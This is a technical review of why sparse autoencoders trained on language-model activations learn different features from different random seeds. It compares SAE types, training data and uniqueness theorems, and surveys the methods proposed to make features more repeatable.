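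Features tend to be less repeatable in early layers than in middle ones. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap in Pythia was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. The share of unstable features in the smallest SAEs fell from 22 percent at layer 4 to 3 percent at layer 10 in GPT-2, and from 4 percent at layer 7 to 0.5 percent at layer 18 in Gemma-2. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for Pythia showed no such simple pattern.

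### Types of SAE and the earlier ReLU results

The type of SAE can matter more than any of these settings. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
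|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6 | 76.4 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0 | 56.0 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7 | 52.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9 | 62.4 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
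| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8 | 60.2 |

ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but they reconstruct the activations less well than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains nearly the same share of the variance as a TopK SAE with 32, and is still much more stable. However, it needs almost three times as many latents to describe each activation, which makes each description harder to read.

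TopK and BatchTopK gave nearly identical results, so it makes little difference whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to a whole batch. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, was more stable than ordinary TopK but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents matched the explained variance of a TopK SAE with 80 and had less than a third as many unstable latents, so greater stability does not always come with worse reconstruction.

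These results help explain why earlier studies saw little seed dependence. According to Paulo and Belrose, both Leask and colleagues and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that over 90 percent of latents were shared between seeds in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose suggest that their own result differs because the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU rather than TopK.

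Size is a weak explanation for the difference between Braun and colleagues' results and Paulo and Belrose's. Braun and colleagues' SAEs began with 46,080 latents, but in the one they examined most closely, about 26,000 were still active after training. Paulo and Belrose's GPT-2 SAEs had about 27,600 latents in total, or 36 per activation dimension. The type of SAE is a more plausible explanation. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in ReLU SAEs and gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) than in TopK SAEs. They trained the ReLU and gated SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the difference persisted when they controlled for the number of active latents.

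ReLU and an L1 penalty do not guarantee repeatable features, however. Braun and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs end to end, which means training them to preserve the model's final predictions rather than to reconstruct the activation. Two end-to-end SAEs with different seeds learned quite different features. When they added a loss term that also kept the activations in later layers close to their original values, the features became similar across seeds again. The end-to-end loss alone evidently leaves many ways to produce the same predictions, and the L1 penalty does not narrow them down to one.

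### Different training text and a different kind of network

Changing the training text can alter an SAE's dictionary more than changing the seed. For TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, about 55 percent of latents had a close counterpart when only the seed changed. When the training text changed instead, the share was 29 percent between the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections, and 6 percent between RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple short stories. The SAEs in these data comparisons had the same initialisation seed, which should have made matches easier to find. Each percentage comes from a single pair of SAEs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap between the seed and data comparisons is large.

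The SAEs still reconstructed activations from one another's training text reasonably well. An SAE can therefore remain useful on new text even though training on that text would have produced mostly different features. The list of features an SAE finds depends on both the model and the SAE's training text.

The lowest overlap between seeds comes from outside language modelling. A physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation. It takes a position and a time as input and returns the solution's value there. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained three such networks on each of six problems, then trained three SAEs with different seeds on each network. After one-to-one matching, the average decoder cosine was 0.35, and only 1.5 percent of the pairs had a cosine above 0.7. Each SAE had 512 latents, and the activations had 128 dimensions. The best match among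 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.27, so the agreement was only a little better than chance.

This is surprising because Patil and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the most repeatable type in the GPT-2 comparison. But their SAEs were hardly sparse. They averaged between 77 and 141 active latents for a vector of only 128 numbers, while the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 used 62 or 91 for a vector of 768. With so many active latents for so few dimensions, the penalty may have done little to favour one dictionary over another.

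Patil and colleagues argue that the instability does not undermine their main finding. When they removed a latent that tracked a physical quantity, the change in the network's output was concentrated in a small part of the space and time covered, and they report that this concentration was similar across networks trained with different seeds. However, this test used only the first of the three SAEs for each network, so it provides evidence about the effect of changing the network's seed but not the SAE's.

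### The features that do not reappear

Latents that don't reappear tend to fire less often than those that do. In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose saw a similar pattern at the extremes, where the most active latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the least active had none. In between, the relationship was less regular, and many unmatched latents fired more often than typical matched ones, so a low firing rate is a poor test of whether a particular latent will reappear.

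Unstable latents also respond to different kinds of patterns than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain each latent based on passages where the latent fired. Typical explanations for unstable latents were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" or words ending in "-el". Explanations for stable latents were more often about how words function, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Among explanations that passed a quality check, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of those for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent for unstable latents and 32 percent for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

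Both studies found better explanations for repeatable latents. In the usual test, a language model is given the explanation and predicts which passages activate the latent. Gerasimov and colleagues used 14 passages for each latent, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose used 200 passages, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score for the two Pythia SAEs was 0.72, and latents with counterparts in more SAEs scored higher on average.

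Even so, Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents with good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its encoder and decoder cosines with its assigned partner in the other SAE averaged only about 0.1, and the partner seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. Another unmatched latent, with a score of 0.91, responded to articles and other common words in legal text. They chose these examples because the first latent scored well and its partner poorly, so the examples don't show how common such latents are.

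Some interpretable latents have no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed, so a single SAE misses features that a researcher would recognise as meaningful. The model may not rely on these features, however. A good interpretability score means that a latent's explanation predicts when it fires, and SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also earn high scores.

To measure how much unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of them and compared the damage with that from switching off stable latents. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often and less strongly. At the average frequencies, four unstable latents that never fire on the same token would together fire on 0.72 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for one stable latent, so frequency alone does not bias the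 comparison against the unstable group.

The unstable latents still mattered much less. Removing them barely lowered the explained variance, while removing far fewer stable latents lowered it substantially. Gerasimov and colleagues then put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. The loss changed only modestly even after they removed many unstable latents.

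This finding is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's report of interpretable unmatched latents, partly because the two concern different groups of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues' masking experiment compares the 10 percent of latents that almost never reappear with the 52 percent that almost always do, and leaves out the 38 percent in between. Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents make up 58 percent of the dictionary when they compare two SAEs, so many of them may be more like the middle 38 percent than the 10 percent that almost never reappear.

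The results also measure different things. A latent for country names in Supreme Court citations could be easy to explain and important for predicting legal text, yet have almost no effect on the average loss over ordinary web pages. The effect on average loss is a good measure of how much of the model's everyday behaviour a dictionary captures, but a poor one for finding rare behaviours such as deception, because a latent that fires on one token in 500 could matter a great deal on that token. As a group, the unstable latents also cover much the same directions in every run, so their small individual effects do not mean that they are noise.

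## Why equally good runs settle on different features

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well and still contain different features, for one of two reasons. Training may have stopped at different local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change improves, although better ones may exist. Or several dictionaries may be equally good, so that even a perfect training procedure would have to pick one arbitrarily. More training or more data can help in the first case but not in the second, where the dictionaries all have the same loss.

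### Local optima

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to local optima, which SAEs can have because their loss is non-convex. With a convex loss, the average of two sets of weights is never worse than the worse of the two, and training cannot get stuck in a poor optimum. But averaging a good SAE with a copy whose latents are in a different order blends unrelated latents, and the result reconstructs badly even though both originals are good. This kind of non-convexity is harmless because the reordered copy contains the same features. Non-convexity therefore makes seed dependence possible, but it does not explain why the optima contain different features rather than the same features in a different order.

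TopK may make the problem worse because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change which latents are among the $k$ largest. Paulo and Belrose suggest this as a reason TopK SAEs are less repeatable than ReLU SAEs, but do not test it. They also remark that one might have expected different local optima to share more features than they found.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents plateaus with longer training. This plateau could reflect either ties or local optima that further training cannot escape, so the effect of training length does not separate the two causes.

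Another of their experiments suggests ties or near-ties. They built a new SAE from features that had reappeared in many runs, then trained it briefly. All the starting features had reappearance probabilities of about 0.3 or more, but some moved during training to directions with lower probabilities. If SAEs learned seed-specific directions only because training got stuck, an SAE that started with repeatable features should have been unlikely to move towards them.

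### What the uniqueness theorems require

Dictionary learning, the older field that includes SAEs, has theorems about when only one dictionary can fit the data. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) consider data vectors of the form $y = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are the dictionary's directions and each code $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. They call the coding unique if every equally sparse coding of the data uses the same directions, up to order and scale. Uniqueness requires enough sparsity, directions that are not too similar, and features that occur in varied combinations.

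The spark condition combines the requirements on sparsity and directions. It requires that two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries never produce the same vector. This holds exactly when any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ linearly independent directions, so $2k$ cannot exceed $d$. The SAEs that Patil and colleagues trained on physics networks do not meet this condition. They averaged at least 77 active latents in a space of 128 dimensions, and any 154 directions in such a space are linearly dependent. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect their features to repeat.

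For a dictionary of $m$ directions, Hillar and Sommer prove that

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen codes provide enough variety. With 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, as in the main GPT-2 experiment, $N$ has more than 360 digits, while each of those SAEs trained on a billion activations. The number is sufficient rather than necessary, and a large enough random sample typically gives a unique coding too. Even so, no real corpus comes close to the size that this guarantee assumes.

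Real activations also contain noise, so uniqueness can hold only approximately. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that if the codes are diverse enough and the original dictionary meets a version of the spark condition, any other dictionary that fits the data well must be close to the original.

Language-model activations may break each of these conditions. The true number of features active on a token is unknown, so an SAE's $k$ may be wrong. Some features occur only together with others, as when a special case always appears with its general category. Several features may also lie in a low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent. The theorems also require activations to be sparse sums of fixed directions, and they do not guarantee that training will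 find the dictionary they describe.

### Three latents on a circle

The simplest exact tie occurs in a plane. Suppose the inputs lie uniformly on a circle of radius one, and an SAE has three latents whose decoder directions are 120 degrees apart. The latents' strengths cannot be negative, and at most two latents can be active. Every input then lies between two neighbouring directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$. If $\varphi$ is the angle from $d_1$ to the input, the SAE can reconstruct it exactly as

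$$x = \frac{\sin(120^\circ - \varphi)}{\sin 120^\circ}\, d_1 + \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin 120^\circ}\, d_2 .$$

The input at 60 degrees, halfway between $d_1$ and $d_2$, is $d_1 + d_2$. Both coefficients are non-negative for any angle from 0 to 120 degrees, so the three latents can reconstruct every input on the circle exactly.

The argument holds wherever the first latent points, so rotating all three directions together gives a different dictionary with the same zero error and the same sparsity. After a rotation of 60 degrees, each old direction lies midway between two new ones, and its cosine similarity with either is only 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no features, although they describe the same circle equally well. If each run's rotation were random, about 76 percent of pairs of runs would share all three features and the rest would share none.

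With four latents at 90 degrees, the worst rotation is 45 degrees. The lowest best cosine is then 0.71, just above the threshold, so every latent passes whatever the rotation. A count of shared features would show perfect agreement even if all four latents pointed 45 degrees away from their matches in the other run. Different rotations are equally good in both cases, but only the three-latent SAE would look seed-dependent.

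A TopK SAE with two active latents reconstructs every point on the circle perfectly at any rotation, so neither more data nor a different distribution of inputs can break this tie. An L1 penalty can break it if the inputs cluster at certain angles. The two strengths add up to $2\cos(60^\circ - \varphi)$, which is 1 for an input that coincides with a latent and 2 for an input midway between two latents, so the penalty is lower when latents point at the clusters. For uniform inputs, the average penalty is the same at every rotation, so the tie remains.

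### Shared subspaces in GPT-2

If rotations like this one cause seed dependence, the unstable latents in different runs should be different directions within the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on their 96 SAEs. They measured the size of the space that a set of decoder directions fills by its effective rank,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} ,$$

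where the singular values $\sigma_i$ describe how far the set extends along each of its principal axes. A set that extends equally along all 768 axes of GPT-2's residual stream has an effective rank of 768.

With equal numbers of latents in each set, the effective rank was 59 to 65 percent of the maximum for unstable latents and 80 to 81 percent for stable ones, depending on how strictly the two groups were defined. The unstable latents do fill a smaller space, but its effective rank is still about 450 to 500, far more than that of a single plane. The space could consist of many small subspaces, each with its own tie, but effective rank alone cannot show that.

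The unstable latents span much the same space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main axes of the unstable latents in one SAE and showed that they captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable latents as that SAE's own axes did. A linear classifier trained to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE also worked about as well on another. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. If a tenth of the latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would give an F1 score of only 0.18.

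To check that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, they also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost every time, but latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time. The spark condition explains this instability, because the 20 features share only two dimensions.

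But rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. If another run had 20 latents pointing in random directions within the same plane, one of them would almost always lie within 46 degrees of any given latent. A rate of 25 percent means the learned latents either cluster around a few directions or point partly outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces of these latents agreed between runs more closely than expected by chance.

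The data still contained information about the 20 original features. Gerasimov and colleagues took the data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error to that latent's direction and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the latents had been, but putting them into the dictionary and retraining the encoder did not improve the reconstruction. The SAE's loss can therefore fail to favour the right directions even when the data contain information about them. The clustering also relied on knowing how many features lay in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model.

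Gerasimov and colleagues treat these results as evidence for one mechanism, not proof that it produces every unstable feature in a real model. In a control experiment, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds. The stable features, at least, must therefore depend on structure that GPT-2 learned in training, because SAE training alone does not produce them.

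### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts in language models seem to form circles and other curved shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such shapes, which they call manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, ages and years follow smooth curves or surfaces. The shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the output probabilities gradually too.

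An SAE can represent such a shape in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues use the term capture for cases where a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and their strengths give the position on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own section. Dilution lies between these extremes, where many latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the whole shape. In artificial data with known shapes, TopK SAEs moved from shattering through capture to dilution as the number of active latents increased.

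On Llama, five types of SAE all produced something close to dilution. Reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. For the years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that seed dependence is natural because several sets of latents can cover the same shape equally well. They also prove a recovery theorem, but its conditions are strict. For a shape in a $k$-dimensional space, the cosine between any two dictionary directions must be below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. For a circle in a plane, this limit is one third. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart have cosines of −0.5, so the theorem does not guarantee their recovery.

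This argument is plausible, but their experiments on Llama vary the type, size and sparsity of the SAE, not its seed. A direct test would compare groups of latents across seeds. Decoder cosine groups latents poorly, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in different directions. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosine did not recover the groups, but statistics on which latents fire together did. If their explanation is right, groups formed from these statistics should match across seeds even where the individual latents do not.

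### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Dictionary size is another reason an SAE's features may not be unique. Leask and colleagues ask whether SAEs find canonical units, which would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their GPT-2 SAEs of the same size shared 94 percent of their latents. But 657 of the 1,536 latents (43 percent) in a larger SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. A dictionary can therefore be repeatable at a given size without being the only reasonable list of features.

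Many latents in large SAEs are also combinations of other features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents and explained 55 percent of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

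Combinations such as "blue square" can be equally good features for an SAE to learn. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of three colours and three shapes, and room for one more. It can lower its L1 penalty by using the extra latent for one of the nine combinations, so that one latent is active instead of two when that combination appears. If all nine are equally common, each lowers the penalty by the same amount, and SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different ones.

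Feature splitting, in which a general latent in a small SAE becomes several specific ones in a larger SAE, could create similar ties. Feature absorption could too, but Paulo and Belrose argue that it isn't the main cause of seed dependence. Besides the effect of training length, they point out that absorption and seed dependence move in opposite directions when the number of active latents changes, and that only a larger dictionary increases both.

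### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of this variation is compatible with a single underlying set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ atomic directions, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that no combination of up to $2K$ directions nearly cancels out, which is a stronger form of the spark condition, and that the strengths vary freely within every set of $K$ features. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that fits the activations exactly is less efficient than the atomic one. In particular, a smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active features for some inputs.

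The theorem does not show that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its strong conclusion could count as evidence against the assumption. Real SAEs are also too small and only approximate the activations. A second theorem covers this case. If $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is active, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers the atom whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_{(j)} ,$$

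where $p_{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most common atom and $C$ is a constant. An SAE thus recovers an atom that is common enough compared with all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. The loss need not be the lowest possible, only within a constant factor of it. For common atoms, neither local optima nor ties should therefore matter, and different seeds should agree. However, the theorem requires the SAE to use the correct $K$, and it can guarantee only a small part of a large dictionary. If the atoms' frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of $m$.

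It also assumes that no atom always brings another with it. Without this assumption, directions are no longer unique. Suppose feature $j$, such as "dog", occurs only when feature $i$, such as "pet", is also present. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\, a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i) ,$$

where $z$ and $a$ are the strengths and directions. Both sides use two latents that fire on the same inputs as before, but the direction for "dog" has changed. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are perpendicular, its cosine with the original direction is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which drops below 0.7 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.02. Two runs could therefore agree exactly on when "dog" is active and still fail to match.

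Training a TopK SAE does not select a particular value of $\lambda$, since the error and the number of active latents are the same for all of them. An L1 penalty does depend on $\lambda$. Once the new direction is rescaled to length one, the strengths add up to $z_i + (\lambda + \sqrt{1+\lambda^2})\,z_j$, which increases with $\lambda$, so the penalty is lowest at the smallest value allowed. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that regularisation leaves fewer near-equivalent solutions. If "dog" is never stronger than "pet", $\lambda$ can also be negative. Shifting some of the "pet" direction into the "dog" latent then lowers the L1 penalty. This is a form of absorption, and the same distortion can appear in run after run.

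Peng and colleagues explain feature splitting by the number of latents available to a family of features. With one latent for "pet", "dog" and "cat", an SAE learns a mixture that fires for all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn each feature separately, and the general latent returns. They found this pattern for words starting with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, the general latent covered 88 to 100 percent of each of four subgroups. With 2,048 latents, it covered one subgroup fully and 24 to 39 percent of each of the other three, but with 131,072 it again covered at least 93 percent of each subgroup. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so the limit on active latents may have caused it.

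The main experiments used two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the 8-billion-parameter llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different text collections, some of which overlapped, shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. These results are evidence that a larger dictionary or a new corpus does not replace most features, at least in this kind of model. The experiments varied dictionary size and training data rather than the seed, so they do not measure seed dependence.

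The theory also suggests another explanation for curved concepts. Peng and colleagues show that a small set of features with correlated strengths can reproduce the shapes formed by dates and colours. On this view, a loop of weekdays could consist of a fixed set of atoms, and a large enough SAE should find the same ones in every run. If the loop is instead a continuous shape with no preferred directions, as in the three-latent example, making the SAE larger will not make the individual directions unique.

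Existing seed comparisons give the theory mixed support. It predicts that seeds should disagree mainly about rare features, which fits the low firing rates of unstable latents in GPT-2 but not the many frequent latents that went unmatched in Pythia. It also predicts that larger dictionaries should recover more atoms, which is hard to reconcile with the falling overlap in Pythia. Peng and colleagues could attribute such failures to a wrong number of active latents, an explanation that is hard to rule out without an independent way to find the right number.

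## Training methods that make features more repeatable

If several dictionaries fit the same activations equally well, changing the training procedure may lead more runs to learn the same one. Researchers have tried restricting the dictionary, fixing the order of the latents, choosing different training text and combining several runs. They measure agreement between seeds in different ways, so readers can use the reported figures to compare each method with its own baseline but not with the other methods. Most tests use vision models or small language models, and the largest model tested is Llama 3.1 8B.

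### Restricting the dictionary

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder direction anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and work with the cluster centres. A relaxed version also allows small deviations from these averages. Its dictionary, with one direction per row, is

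$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, each row of $W$ holds the weights for one latent, and $\Lambda$ is the deviation, which has a fixed maximum size. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ unchanged.

Fel and colleagues compared four runs with different seeds on the vision model DINOv2. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity between dictionaries was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed Archetypal SAE. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.5 and 89.3 percent.

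Some of this agreement may come from a shared starting point, the problem that Brzozowski and Chung identified. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each latent begins at a cluster centre. The method may also not carry over to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text activations.

A simpler restriction is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook added the term

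$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2\right)$$

to the loss of TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M. They also kept every decoder direction at length one, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. Across three seeds, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

However, the penalty disabled about 90 percent of the latents. In the SAE with 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained. Thirty-five percent of those, or about 600, were shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of similar size to check.

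They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A language model judged whether the change in the text matched the latent's explanation. Among latents with a valid explanation, the success rate was 6.3 percent without the penalty and 13.0 percent with it. All 300 sampled latents had a valid explanation in the unpenalised SAE, compared with 185 of 300 in the penalised one. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0 percent.

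Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing how the loss measures error. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so the ordinary squared error may do little to fix their directions. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, their alternative is

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r .$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary squared error, and raising $\alpha$ towards 1 gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. Higher values could reduce the share of unstable latents, but they substantially lowered the explained variance.

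### Ordering the latents

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, number the latents and train the first ones to reconstruct the activation without the rest. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\, M_\ell\, \mathrm{TopK}(z) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $M_\ell$ sets every latent after number $\ell$ to zero and $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to that cut-off. The first latent affects every term of the sum and the last affects only one, so training should put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few cut-offs, so the latents between two cut-offs remain interchangeable.

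Wang, Quach and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and all strengths are non-negative. But the spark condition already makes the dictionary unique apart from order and scale, and matching rules ignore order. Ordering therefore makes features more repeatable only if it also gives one set of directions a lower loss than another, which it does not always do. For example, rotating the three latents on a circle together leaves every term of the loss unchanged, so the tie remains.

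Ordered SAEs had mixed results on real models. On layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with nine seeds and 4,096 latents, the positions of matched latents in different runs had a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The first latents agreed better across seeds than those of two Matryoshka variants, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia 70M, with five seeds for each of two text collections, ordered SAEs were more consistent than one variant only for about the first 128 latents, and were less consistent than the other. Ordered SAEs also took more compute to train and reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly less well, so Wang, Quach and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses.

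They also trained ordered SAEs on different text collections with the same seed. The average cosine similarity over the full dictionary was 0.8, but they suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their shared starting weights.

### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose in *FaithfulSAE* that SAEs become less repeatable when their training text is unfamiliar to the model. They therefore had the model generate the training text, prompted only with the token that marks the start of a text. For each setting, they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds, matched their decoder directions one to one and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between the matched directions was at least 0.7.

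On Pythia 2.8B, the SAEs shared 29 percent of features when trained on the model's own text and 13 to 22 percent when trained on three instruction datasets, whose requests and answers differ from the text Pythia learned from. On Pythia 1.4B, the figure was 71 percent for the model's own text and for two of the instruction datasets, and 61 percent for the third.

Ordinary web text did about as well as text from the model itself, or better. The table shows the percentage of shared features for two web-based collections and for the model's own text.

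| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.1 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8 | 57.9 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9 | 42.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

The model's own text was never the best and was the worst for four of the five models, although gaps of a point or two mean little with a single pair of SAEs. Cho and colleagues think the generated text may have lacked variety because it began with only a small part of the model's vocabulary.

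Classifiers also did best in 12 of 18 comparisons when they used reconstructions from SAEs trained on the generated text. In five of seven models, these SAEs had fewer latents that fired very often on random tokens. Cho and colleagues regard such latents as a sign of features the model does not really have. For repeatability, though, the results support avoiding unfamiliar text rather than replacing web text with generated text.

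### Combining several runs

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs side by side and penalise differences between them. To compute the penalty, they take one minus the mean maximum cosine similarity of each pair of SAEs, average this over all pairs, and multiply by a constant. They also restart an SAE with new weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

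On the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, they trained five SAEs with 6 to 30 active latents. The penalty lowered the reconstruction error of the sparsest SAE from 0.00160 to 0.00132 but raised that of the least sparse from 0.00105 to 0.00114. When they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, its prediction loss was 9.4 to 10.1 with the penalty and 9.7 to 10.8 without it. GPT-2's normal loss on the same text was 3.12, so none of the reconstructions was a good substitute for the original activations.

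Agreement between SAEs trained together is weak evidence of repeatability, because the penalty directly rewards that agreement. A proper test would be to train a second group with new seeds and compare the two groups. On GPT-2, Marks and colleagues evaluated reconstruction and prediction loss instead.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, train the SAEs separately and combine them afterwards. In their simplest method, naive bagging, they average the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs that differ only in their starting weights:

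$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \hat{x}^{(j)} .$$

Averaging the outputs of $J$ SAEs trained with different seeds cancels some of the errors that vary with the seed. Because the decoders are linear, the result is equivalent to one SAE with $J$ times as many latents, each at $1/J$ of its original strength. This combined SAE keeps features that only one run found, but it also contains up to $J$ near-copies of the features that every run found. About $J$ times as many latents are active for each input, which makes the description harder to read.

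Gerasimov and colleagues avoid these problems by building a pooled dictionary with one copy of each of the most repeatable features. They build it in five steps.

1. They train several TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds.
2. They go through all the latents one at a time and add a latent to the pool only if its decoder cosine with every latent already in the pool is below 0.7.
3. They estimate how often each latent in the pool reappears across the SAEs from the first step.
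4. They keep the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities, which is the size of one original SAE.
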